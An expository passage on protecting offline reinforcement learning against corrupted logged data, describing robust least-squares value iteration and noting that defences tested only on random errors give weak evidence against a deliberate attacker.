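In offline reinforcement learning, the defender can build protection into the planning calculation. Wu and colleagues describe a robust version of least-squares value iteration that Zhang and others published in 2021. The ordinary version uses regression to estimate how good each action is, then improves the estimates step by step. The robust version has a probabilistic guarantee for environments in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Zhang and others also proved that, in such environments, learning from a log is harder to protect than learning by acting. A system with only a log cannot try an action again to check a suspicious reward.

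Some other methods for corrupted logs address random errors. Sasnauskas and colleagues place DeFog (2023) and LHF (2025) in this group. Both filter the recorded histories during training. Random errors partly cancel out over many records, but an attacker can push every error in the same direction. Success against random errors is therefore weak evidence that a method would stop an attacker from steering the plan.
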